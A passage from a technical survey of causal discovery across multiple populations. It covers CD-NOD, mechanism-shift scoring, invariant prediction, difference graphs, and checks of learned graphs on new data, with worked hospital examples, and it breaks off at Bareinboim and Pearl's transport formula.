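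Huang and colleagues' CD-NOD extends the PC algorithm by adding a variable that labels the population each sample came from, or the time it was collected. They prove that two variables lack an edge in the true graph if and only if they are independent given the label and some set of the other variables. The proof allows unmeasured common causes only if they are constant within each population, such as a hospital-wide policy, which excludes night shifts that only some of the patients work. It also assumes faithfulness and no selection into the sample.

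If X has a mean of 0 at both hospitals but varies more at B, its correlation with the hospital label is zero, and a test based on partial correlations would miss the difference. Huang and colleagues therefore use a kernel test, which can detect other kinds of dependence.

### How a shift can reveal a direction

Suppose again that exercise (X) improves sleep (Y) in the same way at two hospitals, but exercise varies more at hospital B. The slope for predicting Y from X is then the same at both, while the slope for predicting X from Y is higher at B (0.8 rather than 0.5). With Gaussian data, neither hospital's records alone could be used to tell whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

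PC can orient the edge X – Y once the dataset label is in the graph. Y is independent of the label given X, so PC keeps only the edges label – X and X – Y and concludes that X is not a collider. Since the label's edge points to X, the other edge must be X → Y.

A change in the mechanism for Y can also identify the direction of the edge. If the noise in Y had a variance of 1 at A and 4 at B, while X had the same distribution at both, X would be independent of the dataset label. Y would then be a collider between X and the label, which again gives X → Y.

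Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, prove that this holds for mechanisms of any form, under faithfulness. If either factor of the true factorisation changes, both factors of the reversed one do:

| What differs between the hospitals | Changed factors if X → Y | Changed factors if Y → X |
|---|---|---|
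| p(X) | 1 | 2 |
| p(Y given X) | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

As with PC, exact coincidences are an exception. Suppose that X has a variance of 1 at both hospitals, and that the mechanism at B is ½X plus noise with a variance of 1.75. Y then has a variance of 2 at both hospitals, so only one factor changes in either direction, and counting the changes cannot show which direction is correct.

Sometimes a single label can also rule out an unmeasured common cause. Mooij and colleagues describe an algorithm by Gregory Cooper, called LCD, that checks whether X depends on the label, Y depends on X, and Y is independent of the label given X. If all three hold and X doesn't affect the label, then X must cause Y and the two can't share an unmeasured cause. Such a cause would make X a collider, so Y would still depend on the label given X. Geneticists have used this pattern with DNA variants as labels,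 since a gene's activity doesn't change a person's DNA.

### When both mechanisms change

The last row of the table is a tie for two hospitals, but CD-NOD can sometimes break it when there are more. It relies on the idea that the mechanism for the cause and the mechanism for the effect change independently of each other. Let Y = X + noise at four hospitals:

| Hospital | Variance of X | Variance of noise in Y | Variance of Y | Variance of X left after predicting it from Y |
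|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The variance of X does not predict the variance of the noise in the causal direction, but the variance of Y completely determines the last column in the reverse direction. Huang and colleagues measure the dependence in each direction and choose the direction with less. If the dependence is large in both, they leave the edge undirected, because a common cause may be causing both changes.

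Their theorem guarantees that the direction of an edge can be identified if the mechanism of at least one of its two variables changes, provided that the changes are independent when both mechanisms change. Unlike LiNGAM, it doesn't require linear mechanisms or non-Gaussian noise. But a researcher with data from two hospitals sees at most one change in each mechanism, and so can't judge whether the changes are independent.

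### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters and colleagues published in 2016, looks for the direct causes of one target variable. It tests each set of other variables and keeps a set if the target's conditional distribution given that set is the same in every population. It then returns the variables that appear in every set it kept.

Suppose the true graph is exercise → sleep → mood and the target is mood. If the hospitals differ in how much patients exercise and in how well exercise helps them sleep, only two sets pass the test, sleep alone and sleep with exercise. The method correctly returns sleep, the only variable in both. If the hospitals differ only in how much patients exercise, exercise alone also passes. No variable is then in all three sets, so the method returns nothing. This avoids naming a cause that the data can't support, and the method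 can identify more causes when the hospitals differ in more ways.

According to Mooij and colleagues, the original method assumes that relationships are linear, that the target's mechanism doesn't change, that the target shares no unmeasured cause with its direct causes, and that no cycle runs through the target. Its confidence statements don't require faithfulness, and later work extended the method to nonlinear relationships.

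Perry and colleagues point out that running this method on every variable in turn to get the whole graph would require every variable's mechanism to stay the same across the datasets, which would leave no changes to learn from.

### Sparse shifts

Perry and colleagues instead assume that some, but not all, mechanisms change between populations, which they call the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. Their Mechanism Shift Score counts how many of a candidate graph's conditional distributions differ between two populations, summed over all pairs. If faithfulness holds and the populations share a graph, no graph can score lower than the true one.

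Take the triangle of age, blood pressure and heart disease, in which PC can't orient any edge. Hospital B has older patients than A. Hospital C has A's age distribution but treats blood pressure more aggressively, so only the mechanism for blood pressure differs from A's. The six possible causal orders score as follows:

| Causal order | A and B | A and C | B and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
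| Age, blood pressure, heart disease | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Age, heart disease, blood pressure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Blood pressure, age, heart disease | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Heart disease, age, blood pressure | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Blood pressure, heart disease, age | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Heart disease, blood pressure, age | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The true order is strictly better than the others. Running PC on the pooled data with a single hospital label recovers less. The label has edges to age and blood pressure, which is enough to orient both arrows into heart disease but leaves the edge between age and blood pressure unoriented. If a fourth hospital differed from A only in how it treats heart disease, the label would have edges to all three variables, and PC could not orient any edge. Adding that hospital would thus remove information from the pooled analysis. Comparing pairs of hospitals avoids this loss,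 because each hospital still differs from A in only one mechanism.

When shifts are dense, the score can't distinguish the orders. If every mechanism changes between every pair of hospitals, for example, all six orders score 3 for each pair.

Perry and colleagues also give a lower bound on the chance that the true graph has the uniquely lowest score. If each mechanism differs between two populations with probability ρ, the bound for n populations is

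1 − m · (1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^⌊n/2⌋

where m is the number of DAGs in the equivalence class and ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. For the triangle, m is 6. Guaranteeing a 95% chance takes 34 populations if ρ is 0.5, and 102 if it is 0.1 or 0.9. The bound is pessimistic, since three hospitals sufficed above, but it shows that shifts can be too rare as well as too common.

In simulations where Perry and colleagues told the methods exactly which distributions differed, the score recovered the whole graph as the number of populations grew, while PC on the pooled data with a population label recovered only the equivalence class. With finite samples and nonlinear mechanisms, the score worked best with a kernel test and noticeably worse with partial correlations. They also tried it on the Sachs protein measurements from nine experimental conditions. The directions mostly matched the agreed network, but the analysis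 started from that network's equivalence class, so it tested only the orientation of edges already known.

The sparsity of the shifts is hard to verify, and how sparse they look depends on the sample size. With enough patients, a test may detect tiny differences in every mechanism, and the number of detected shifts becomes uninformative. Perry and colleagues note that the method could therefore do better on a limited sample, where only the large changes show up, than with perfect knowledge of the distributions.

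### Fixed functions and shifting noise

The sparse-shift approach allows a mechanism to change in any way but requires some mechanisms to stay the same. Two recent results instead require every variable's noise to change and the function that turns causes and noise into effects to stay the same in every dataset.

Suppose Y = X + noise, where X and the noise both have variance 1 at hospital A, and have variances 4 and 2 at hospital B. Both factors of the joint distribution change between hospitals, whether it is factored as X → Y or Y → X, so counting changes doesn't determine the direction. The slope of Y on X is 1 at both hospitals, while the slope of X on Y rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If the function relating cause to effect can't change, the arrow must be X → Y. This argument fails if both variances grow by the same proportion, because the slope of X on Y then stays at 0.5.

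A slope is not enough to describe a nonlinear mechanism. For such mechanisms, Montagna (2025) proves in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* that data from a base population and two others determine the whole graph, however many variables it has. The density of the data depends on the noise and on how the mechanisms stretch and squeeze that noise. The effect of the mechanisms is the same in every population, so subtracting the base population's log-density from each of the other two removes it. Comparing the two differences then separates the contributions of the individual noise terms.

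The theorem assumes invertible, smooth mechanisms, no unmeasured common causes, and Gaussian noise whose variances differ enough between populations. It excludes coincidences like the proportional change above.

Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, remove the Gaussian assumption and still need only three populations. They take two differences between the populations' log-density gradients and compute their ratio for each variable. For a variable with no effects in the graph, this ratio depends only on that variable's own noise. If X causes Y and there are no other variables, the ratio for Y is independent of X, while the ratio for X depends on Y, which gives the direction. They contrast this with earlier work that needed more populations as the number of variables grew.

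Three datasets suffice when the distributions are known exactly. With real data, one would have to estimate gradients of densities, subtract them and divide the results, and each step amplifies errors. Both papers test their theory on simulated data. The assumptions are also hard to meet in hospitals, since the function changes if a drug works better on B's patients than on A's. Montagna and Locatello show that one can detect from the data whether some noise terms did not shift, but leave open how much of the graph one can still recover in that case.

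### Several populations with experiments

In a causal graph, a population label and an experiment label both point to the variables whose mechanisms they change. *Causal discovery from observational and interventional data across multiple environments* (Li, Jaber and Bareinboim, 2023) shows that, with observational data alone, learning from several populations is equivalent to learning from one population under interventions with unknown targets.

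When the data include experiments as well as different populations, the paper that introduces S-FCI argues that population differences and experimental effects need separate treatment. Its example is research on bonobos meant to inform human medicine. The species differ in kidney function whether or not anybody edits a gene, so comparing an edited bonobo with an unedited human mixes two kinds of difference. The S-FCI algorithm therefore gives each pair of populations its own label and each experiment another, and looks for conditional distributions that stay the same across these comparisons. The paper criticises JCI because pooling can miss some of this information, even within one population.

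S-FCI allows unmeasured common causes, so it returns an equivalence class and not a single DAG. It assumes that:

- all populations share one causal graph, including its unmeasured variables;
- there is no selection into the sample;
- every population has observational data;
- experiments in different populations never produce exactly the same mechanism.

The last assumption is reasonable for bonobos and humans but harder to defend for two hospitals that fix a drug's dose at the same level.

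The output is useful for effect transport, which requires a selection diagram. S-FCI learns as much of that diagram as the data allow.

### Different graphs with one causal order

The methods so far return one graph for all the populations. In *Leveraging heterogeneity for identifiability*, Chang and Taskin (2026) give each population its own graph and assume only that the graphs share a causal order. Their Bayesian method for linear Gaussian data scores each possible order on each dataset and combines the scores.

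Suppose hospital A has the full triangle of age, blood pressure and heart disease, while B's doctors have removed the effect of age on blood pressure. A's data fit all six orders equally well. B's graph is the collider age → heart disease ← blood pressure, which fits only the two orders that put heart disease last. Together, the hospitals leave two candidates:

- age, blood pressure, heart disease
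- blood pressure, age, heart disease

Chang and Taskin prove that the approach can do no better than this. Swapping the first two variables in an order never changes the score, because no independence pattern can orient an arrow between them. Here, we know the arrow runs from age to blood pressure because blood pressure doesn't change anyone's age. Chang and Taskin also show that, under a standard model of random graphs, the number of datasets needed to reach this limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables.

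For methods that score each dataset separately, adding datasets from hospitals with the same graph doesn't rule out any further orders. This runs against the common view that similar graphs make joint learning easier. For example, when X → Y at both hospitals and only the variance of X differs, Chang and Taskin's score can't orient the edge, but a method that uses a hospital label can. Extra patients from a hospital with the same graph still help to find the edges.

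They suggest that joint scoring also protects against failures of faithfulness, because an order that fits one dataset by accident will usually fit the others badly. This protection depends on the other datasets. In the physiotherapy example, the cancellation at hospital B means that a wrong order, with sleep last, needs two arrows, while the true order needs three. Adding hospital A doesn't help, because its full triangle needs three arrows in any order. A hospital where exercise has no direct effect on mood needs two arrows in the true order and three in the wrong one. Adding one such hospital produces a tie, and adding two gives the true order fewer arrows in total than the wrong one.

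Chang and Taskin defend assuming a common order with the example of genes, where a link may appear or vanish but an upstream gene rarely becomes a downstream one. In their simulations, the method remained stable when this assumption was slightly wrong.

### One graph, related graphs or informative differences

When B's doctors have removed the arrow from age to blood pressure, the two approaches give different answers. D-Struct returns one graph, so it keeps the arrow for both hospitals or drops it for both. Chang and Taskin's method can return the correct graph for each hospital but does not determine the order of age and blood pressure.

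PC with a hospital label returns a single triangle with every arrow in the right direction. Age is independent of the label, so blood pressure is a collider between them. Heart disease is independent of the label given age and blood pressure, which orients the arrow from blood pressure to heart disease. The remaining arrow must run from age to heart disease to avoid a cycle. But the triangle includes age → blood pressure, which is missing at B. Mooij and colleagues explain that a joint graph contains every arrow that exists in any of the populations. The label's arrow into blood pressure shows that the mechanism for blood pressure differs between hospitals, but a researcher would have to look at B separately to discover that age has no effect on it there.

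If the hospitals share a graph and differ only by chance, combining them gives a larger sample but no shifts to learn from. Plain pooling is then safe, and a penalty for disagreement adds little. If they share a graph but differ in a few mechanisms, a label or the Mechanism Shift Score can use those differences to reveal arrow directions that no amount of data from one hospital would reveal. If the graphs themselves differ, a method that allows separate graphs is better for anyone who needs to know what holds at a particular hospital.

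None of these approaches works well when an arrow reverses between populations. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a car, whose engine drives the wheels uphill and whose wheels drive the engine downhill. No single causal order fits both cases, and the joint graph has a cycle, which CD-NOD and the Mechanism Shift Score don't allow. JCI can represent this if the underlying learner permits cycles, but the resulting graph has arrows in both directions and doesn't show which one applies uphill and which downhill.

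## How is a learned graph checked on new data, and what have the checks found?

Researchers who have learned a graph from hospital A's patients can check it on hospital B's records by running the learner again and counting the edges that differ, but that count reflects both real changes and sampling error. Other checks test A's graph against B's data, compare the two hospitals' mechanisms, or look for contradictions in the learner's output.

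### Testing the independences that a graph implies

The simplest check is to test at B the conditional independences that A's graph implies. Suppose A's graph is age → heart disease ← blood pressure, plus heart disease → hospital admission. It implies that age and blood pressure are independent, and that admission is independent of each of them given heart disease. If a test at B clearly rejects one of these independences, B's true graph may be different, or the dependence may come from a hidden common cause or from how B selects patients.

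Testing the independences a graph implies can't reveal superfluous edges. A graph that joins every pair of variables implies no independences, so it passes on any dataset. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of rats and mice in space that also tested whether variables connected in its graph were dependent, which can catch some of these edges. Neither test can distinguish graphs in the same equivalence class.

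It is also unclear how many failures to expect. Eulig and colleagues tested three real datasets for which there is a widely accepted graph or a good guess at one. They used a 5% significance level, so a correct graph should fail about 5% of its tests if the tests work as intended:

| Dataset | Variables | Cases | Implied independences rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sachs protein measurements | 11 | 853 | 8% |
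| Fuel consumption of car models | 6 | 398 | 50% |
| Delays in a cloud computing system | 39 | 432 | 22% |

A rule that rejects any graph failing more than 5% of its tests would have rejected all three accepted graphs. The graphs could be wrong, but the tests could also be at fault. Shah and Peters proved that no useful test of conditional independence keeps its false-positive rate at the chosen level for every continuous distribution, so the true rate on real data is unknown.

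### Comparing a graph with shuffled versions of itself

Eulig and colleagues compare the graph with copies that keep its arrows but shuffle the names of the variables. For each graph, they count the implied independences that tests reject, then calculate the share of shuffled graphs with no more rejections than the original. If that share is below 5%, the original is better than random. All the graphs imply the same number of independences, with conditioning sets of the same sizes, so faulty tests should affect them all to a similar degree.

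All three accepted graphs passed, including the car graph. The test is harder to pass than "better than random" suggests. Eulig and colleagues simulated experts who knew every arrow among 80% of the variables and guessed the rest, and on average the simulated experts' graphs failed on all three datasets.

Some small graphs can't pass this test, whatever the data. The four variables in the hospital admission graph can be assigned to its points in 24 ways. Swapping age and blood pressure doesn't change the graph, so 2 of the 24 versions, or 8%, imply exactly the same independences as the original. The share of versions that fit the data at least as well as the original is therefore always at least 8%, and passing requires a share below 5%. Eulig and colleagues calculate this minimum first and treat the graph as untestable if it is above the significance level.

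A correct graph can also fail because there are too few cases. In simulations with ten variables and ten cases, the true graph failed on average. With so little data, the tests reject almost nothing for any graph, so the original has no advantage over its shuffled versions. Eulig and colleagues call a graph that fails "falsified", but a failure at a small hospital may only mean that the hospital has few patients. Researchers could check this by running the test on random samples of A's patients, each the same size as B's sample.

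Among the graphs learned from the protein data, LiNGAM's passed, but those from NOTEARS and CAM (which assumes additive mechanisms) were no better than random. Eulig and colleagues warn that testing a learned graph on the data that produced it is partly circular, because many learners choose the graph to fit the same independences that the test checks. Testing hospital A's graph on hospital B's patients avoids this, although an accidental independence that occurs at both hospitals would still go unnoticed.

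### Testing the difference directly

Suppose the correlation between two variables is 0.10 among 1,000 patients at A and 0.08 among 200 patients at B. At the 5% level, PC keeps the edge at A, where the threshold is 0.062, and deletes it at B, where the threshold is 0.139. The graphs differ, but the correlations differ by only 0.02 on Fisher's z scale, with a standard error of 0.078.

If the correlations are instead 0.5 and 0.2, PC keeps the edge at both hospitals, so the graphs agree even though the correlations differ by more than four standard errors. Comparing yes-or-no decisions about an edge can miss a real difference or report one that isn't there, so it is better to estimate the difference between the correlations.

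Wang, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Estimation of Differences in Causal Graphs*, do this for linear mechanisms with Gaussian noise. Their algorithm, DCI, takes two datasets and returns a difference graph, which has an arrow from X to Y if the strength of that direct effect differs between the populations. The effect may be missing in one of them or only weaker. DCI works in two steps:

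1. It starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes an edge if, for some set of other variables, the regression coefficient relating the pair is the same in both datasets.
2. For each variable that still has an edge, it looks for a set of predictors that leaves the same residual variance in both datasets. Remaining edges from variables in that set point into the variable, and its other edges point out of it.

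Suppose exercise → sleep → mood is the true chain at two hospitals, A and B. Exercise varies more at B, and the effect of sleep on mood is 1 at A and 2 at B. PC returns exercise – sleep – mood at both, so the SHD between the two graphs is zero. DCI deletes the edge between exercise and sleep because regressing sleep on exercise gives a coefficient of 1 at both hospitals. It also deletes the edge between exercise and mood, because exercise has a coefficient of zero at both once sleep is in the regression. It keeps the edge between sleep and mood because the coefficients relating them differ whichever predictors are included. Predicting mood from sleep leaves a residual variance of 1 at both hospitals, so DCI orients that edge as sleep → mood.

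DCI assumes that the hospitals share a causal order and that there are no hidden common causes. It also assumes that differences in the mechanisms don't cancel in the regressions, a condition much like faithfulness. This condition applies only to what changed, so neither hospital's full distribution has to be faithful to its graph.

If a disease changes how a few genes interact, learning two networks of thousands of genes and subtracting one from the other is wasteful. The difference can be estimated directly instead. *Direct Estimation of Difference Between Structural Equation Models in High Dimensions* (Ghoshal and Honorio, 2019) presents a method whose required sample size depends on the size of the difference graph, which contains only the edges that changed, and grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. *Causal reasoning in difference graphs* (2024) studies when a difference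 graph is enough to work out which causal effects have changed.

### Finding changed mechanisms when effects are nonlinear

*iSCAN* (Chen, Bello and colleagues, 2023) uses the second derivative of the log-density to look for changed mechanisms when every cause has a nonlinear effect. Suppose mood has no effects in the graph and equals some function of sleep plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. At a single hospital, the second derivative with respect to mood is then −1 for every patient.

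Now pool the two hospitals. If the mechanism for mood is the same at both, the second derivative is still −1 everywhere. If patients with the same sleep have an average mood that is m units higher at B, it becomes

−1 + r(1 − r)m²

where r is the probability that a patient with those values comes from A. This differs from patient to patient. With m = 2, it is 0 for a patient who is equally likely to come from either hospital and close to −1 for one who almost certainly comes from B. The method therefore estimates how much the second derivative varies in the pooled data, and any variation means that the mechanism has changed.

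iSCAN applies this to one variable at a time. It finds a variable with no effects, decides whether its mechanism changed, removes it and repeats. The output is a list of variables with changed mechanisms. For those variables only, a further step estimates the parents in each population to see whether any arrows differ.

The method doesn't assume faithfulness or need a shared causal graph learned in advance, but it does assume Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes. It doesn't work for linear mechanisms, because in a linear Gaussian model the second derivative is constant for every variable. It must also estimate second derivatives of a density from a finite sample, which is difficult with many variables.

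### Learning from subsets of the variables

Faller and colleagues' self-compatibility check needs only one dataset, because it looks for contradictions between graphs learned from different subsets of the variables. Adding patients would not remove a contradiction caused by a false assumption, so the check can find errors that resampling the patients would miss.

In the physiotherapy example, where exercise and mood were independent by accident, PC returned exercise → sleep ← mood, and the error could not be detected from those three variables alone. The hospital might also record bereavement, which affects mood but is unrelated to exercise and sleep. Given only sleep, mood and bereavement, PC would return sleep → mood ← bereavement. The arrows between sleep and mood point in opposite directions in the two graphs, so at least one graph is wrong. Faller and colleagues also build their example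 from a single accidental independence.

Leaving out exercise also hides a common cause of sleep and mood, and PC assumes there are no hidden common causes. Contradictions could therefore come from the choice of subsets or from a real problem in the full data. For their main experiments, Faller and colleagues use RCD, a relative of LiNGAM that allows hidden common causes.

They propose two scores, both of which are better when lower:

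- The interventional score is the share of pairs of variables for which the graphs imply conflicting causal effects, out of the pairs for which they imply any effect that can be checked. It works only for linear models.
- The graphical score compares each subset's graph with the one obtained by removing the other variables from the full graph, and averages the SHDs.

On 100 simulated datasets that met RCD's assumptions, many of the graphs still contradicted one another. The interventional score correlated at 0.52 with the structural Hamming distance from the true graph, after adjusting for the number of edges in the true graph. The score was useful but far from reliable for choosing between two settings of RCD. Using it, Faller and colleagues selected the more accurate graph in 68% of the datasets and the less accurate one in 28%.

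On the Sachs protein data, two of four cases had medium to bad scores, and the two with good scores also had the most accurate graphs. There is no theoretical guarantee that a good score means a good graph, and no agreed threshold for a bad score. A contradiction also doesn't show that the full graph is wrong, since the error could be in a subset's graph.

For transportability, the check is most useful when the graphs learned at two hospitals differ. If the learner's results contradict each other at hospital B but not at hospital A, an assumption has probably failed at B, or B has too little data. The learned graphs could then differ even if the true graphs are the same.

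### Predicting variables that nobody recorded together

Janzing, Faller and Vankadara (2023), in *Reinterpreting causal discovery as the task of predicting unobserved joint statistics*, propose judging a graph by predictions that researchers can check without an experiment. Suppose one study records exercise and sleep, and another records sleep and mood. If the graph is exercise → sleep → mood and neither pair has a common cause, exercise and mood must be independent given sleep. The two studies then determine the joint distribution of all three variables. For linear Gaussian data with correlations of 0.71 and 0.82, the graph predicts a correlation of 0.58 between exercise and mood. A third study that records both can test this prediction.

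Janzing and colleagues treat causal discovery as a learning problem. Each set of variables recorded together is a training example, and its label is a statistical property, such as whether two variables are independent given a third. A causal graph fitted to these examples predicts the labels of sets that nobody has recorded together.

How well a learned graph should predict depends on how flexible the class of graphs is. Janzing and colleagues measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of sets for which the class can produce every possible combination of labels. If the dimension is small compared with the number of training examples, a graph that fits those examples is unlikely to do much worse on others. They use this dimension to bound the error.

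A simpler bound of the same kind depends on the number of candidate graphs. Suppose researchers have checked 200 randomly chosen statements of the form "X and Y are independent given Z" about ten variables. If they consider only trees, there are 10⁸ candidates, and with 95% probability no tree's error rate over all such statements exceeds its error rate on the 200 by more than 23 percentage points. If they consider every DAG, there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ candidates, and the margin grows to 34 points. A sparse graph that leaves out weak effects can therefore predict better even if it describes the causes less accurately.

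These bounds assume that all the data come from one joint distribution, so they cover new sets of variables but not new populations. At hospital B, where exercise varies more and sleep has a larger effect, the correlation between exercise and mood is 0.87, so the prediction of 0.58 from A's pairs would be wrong, although the predicted independence given sleep would still hold.

### Software projects

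The largest comparison on real data is the study by Hulse and colleagues of 23 software datasets. Most contain records of Java classes, with 20 measurements of each class, such as its length, and the number of bugs. The researchers ran PC, FCI, GES and LiNGAM and measured the overlap between graphs with the Jaccard index. For the bug data, the average overlaps were:

| Comparison | PC | FCI | GES | LiNGAM |
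|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data with a random 10% of rows removed | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| One release of a project and the next | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Different projects | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The paper's figures for PC are inconsistent. Its comparisons of individual projects give overlaps from 0.19 to 0.37, all below the table's average of 0.42. Its chart for successive releases shows nearly all values under 0.5, but the table gives an average of 0.67. The order of the table's rows is the same for all four learners, however, and is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

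The Jaccard index divides the number of edges two graphs share by the number of distinct edges in the two graphs combined. If the graphs have equally many edges, an index of 0.5 means that they share two thirds of their edges, and an index of 0.25, the median for two different learners on the same data, means that they share 40%. Hulse and colleagues therefore overstate the disagreement when they read an index below 0.5 as meaning that more than half the edges in one graph are missing from the other.

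Reversed arrows lower the index further, even between graphs in the same equivalence class. The paper doesn't specify how it counts the undirected edges that PC returns.

Comparing graphs learned after removing 10% of the rows underestimates the noise, because two such subsets have about 90% of their rows in common. If an edge is so weak that a learner finds it half the time, two of these subsets would disagree about it in roughly 14% of cases, and two fresh samples would disagree in 50%. The overlap of 0.84 for PC is therefore higher than one should expect from two independent samples of one project, and the overlap of 0.67 between successive releases may not reflect any real change.

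The projects could well differ in their causal structure, since their overlaps are the lowest for every learner. But without a comparison to a resampling baseline, like the one for the two hospitals, the results show that the graphs are unreliable, not that the projects have different causes of bugs.

The bug data are hard for these learners because the datasets are small, with 111 to 965 rows for 20 measurements, and because several measurements nearly determine one another. For instance, a class's total coupling is roughly the sum of its incoming and outgoing couplings. Once two of these are known, the third adds almost no information, so PC may delete an edge between bugs and any of the three, and small changes in the data can change which edge it deletes.

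PC's graph for version 1.5 of the software project Ant has a path from bugs to lines of code, while its graph for version 1.7 has an arrow from lines of code to bugs. Presumably, longer code leads to more bugs in both versions. Only 11% of the 293 classes in version 1.5, or about 32, have any bugs. Hulse and colleagues conclude that something is wrong with the data.

Overlap can be low even with large samples. The three software management datasets come from simulations with 10,000 rows each, yet removing 10% of the rows reduced the average overlap to 0.64 for PC and 0.29 for LiNGAM. Changing PC's significance level reduced its overlap further, to 0.12, although the levels ranged up to an unrealistic 0.999. On such data, we could learn very little about two populations from a disagreement between their graphs.

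### Twenty learners at one hospital

A study of one Irish maternity hospital shows how much a learned graph can depend on the learner, even when the patients are the same. In *Causal insights into gestational diabetes mellitus*, Zahoor, Constantinou and colleagues (2025) ran 20 learners on the records of 1,808 patients with diabetes in pregnancy. They compared the learned graphs with one that GPT-4 had drafted and two clinicians had revised.

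The learned graphs agreed poorly with the reference graph. Their F1 scores were at most 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. The SHDs ranged from 32 to 125. LiNGAM had the lowest only because it returned few edges, and it found none of the arrows in the reference graph. The reference graph isn't the true graph, but since every learner had the same patients, the differences between learners can't come from the population.

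Zahoor and colleagues combined the 20 graphs by keeping edges that appeared in at least four, which gave a final graph with 75 edges. An edge could therefore be included even if 16 learners left it out. Four of the learners are versions of one algorithm, IAMB, so an error common to those four would be enough to put a wrong edge in the final graph.

The way the researchers handled missing data could limit how well the graph transfers. Some variables were missing for more than 70% of patients, and they coded "missing" as its own category. This keeps patients in the analysis, but two variables that staff leave blank together will then be dependent. A learner would probably join them by an edge that reflects how this hospital keeps records. The edge might be absent at another hospital that uses different forms, even if the biology is identical.

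### Two national surveys

Moffa, Kuipers and colleagues (2023) come closer to comparing two populations in *Sexual abuse and psychotic phenomena*. They learned graphs separately from the 2007 and 2014 surveys of mental health in England, each with nearly 6,000 people. The surveys used the same sampling and almost the same questions. For each survey, they sampled 10,000 DAGs in proportion to how probable each was given the data, and drew the arrows that appeared in at least 10% of them.

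Several findings appeared in both years. Paranoia came early in the graph, close to sexual abuse and bullying, and led to a range of anxiety and mood symptoms. It also had a direct arrow to hallucinations. Its early position surprised the researchers, who had expected mood symptoms to come first.

The graphs from the two surveys agree partly because the researchers allowed arrows from abuse or bullying to symptoms but not the reverse. That rule is reasonable, because the abuse usually came first, but the shared direction of these arrows is therefore no evidence that the learner is reliable. The position of paranoia relative to the other symptoms is better evidence, since the learner was free to place it elsewhere.

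The surveys also differed in that paranoia led to worry in 2007, while worry led to paranoia in 2014. Abuse after age 16 seemed to increase paranoia only in 2007. The cannabis results are confusing because the paper's results section reports weak links to symptoms in 2014 and none in 2007, while its discussion reports the opposite.

Moffa and colleagues don't know whether such differences come from real changes, unmeasured common causes or both. Psychotic disorder rose from 0.4% to 0.7% between the surveys, which could have changed the distribution without changing the graph. Sampling error could also explain much of the difference. For example, an arrow found in 15% of the sampled DAGs for 2007 and 8% for 2014 can appear in the first graph and be missing from the second without any real disagreement between them.

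The reversal between worry and paranoia is particularly weak evidence of a change. Edge directions are often the hardest part of a graph to determine from data, and worry and paranoia could easily affect each other, which a DAG can't represent. The sampled DAGs would allow a better comparison. If paranoia → worry had appeared in 95% of them in 2007 and 5% in 2014, the reversal would be hard to dismiss as noise. Even then, only a resampling baseline would show how often such reversals occur by chance.

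Agreement between the surveys can't rule out errors that affect both. Only 57% of the people invited to each survey took part. If paranoia and low mood both make people less likely to take part, this selection could produce the same false edge in 2007 and 2014.

### Gene networks in two cohorts

Hawe, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Network reconstruction for trans acting genetic loci using multi-omics data*, compared networks learned from two cohorts. They used 683 people aged 62 to 81 from KORA, a study in southern Germany, and 612 people aged 28 to 75 from LOLIPOP, a study of Indian Asian and European people in London. They took genetic variants that influence many distant genes and, in each cohort, learned a network of the molecules involved for each variant.

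The networks are undirected. In the typical method, an edge joins two molecules that remain associated given all the others. Two causes of a common effect would get an edge even if neither affects the other, so agreement between these networks is weaker evidence than agreement between causal graphs.

Methods that used prior information from biological databases, such as known interactions between proteins, produced the graphs that agreed best across the cohorts, partly because they used the same prior information for both. For the two main methods, about half the edges were mostly due to the prior. Edges that replicated without the prior had stronger support in the data, and these are the edges that provide evidence about the two populations.

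Prior information can still be valuable. In simulations with a known network, it improved BDgraph, one of the main methods, as long as fewer than about 30% of the edges in the prior were wrong. Above that threshold, BDgraph did better without the prior. Comparing graphs from real cohorts would not reveal this threshold, because a wrong prior would raise the agreement between them as much as a correct one.

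For their final networks, Hawe and colleagues kept only the edges found in both cohorts. This removes many false edges, but also many true ones. If a method has a 60% chance of finding a real edge in each cohort, it finds that edge in both only 36% of the time. An edge's absence from the merged network therefore doesn't show that the cohorts differ.

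## When does a graph that carries over support predictions in a new population?

Suppose hospitals A and B share the graph exercise → sleep → mood. The graph determines which conditional distributions describe the system, but not what those distributions are. In the earlier example, one more unit of sleep improved mood by one unit at A and by two at B. PC returns the same graph for both hospitals, but a rule fitted at A, which predicts that mood equals sleep, has an average squared error of 1 at A and 6 at B.

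To use A's data for predictions at B, researchers also need to know which mechanisms the two hospitals share. They can then estimate those mechanisms from A's data and the rest from B's.

### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

Bareinboim and Pearl record this knowledge in a selection diagram, where an arrow from an extra node, S, points into every variable whose function or noise might differ between the populations. The important assumptions are the missing S arrows. If a variable has no S arrow, that variable's mechanism is assumed to be the same in both populations.

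In their Los Angeles trial, X is the treatment, Y is recovery and Z is age. Only the distribution of age differs in New York, so the diagram is X → Y ← Z ← S. Writing P for Los Angeles and P* for New York, the effect in New York follows in three steps:

1. By the rules of probability, P\*(y | do(x)) is the sum over all ages z of P\*(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z | do(x)).
2. The treatment doesn't change anyone's age, so P\*(z | do(x)) = P\*(z).
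3. Treatment and age d-separate S from recovery, so the effect at each age is the same in both cities: P\*(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z).

Together these give the transport formula:

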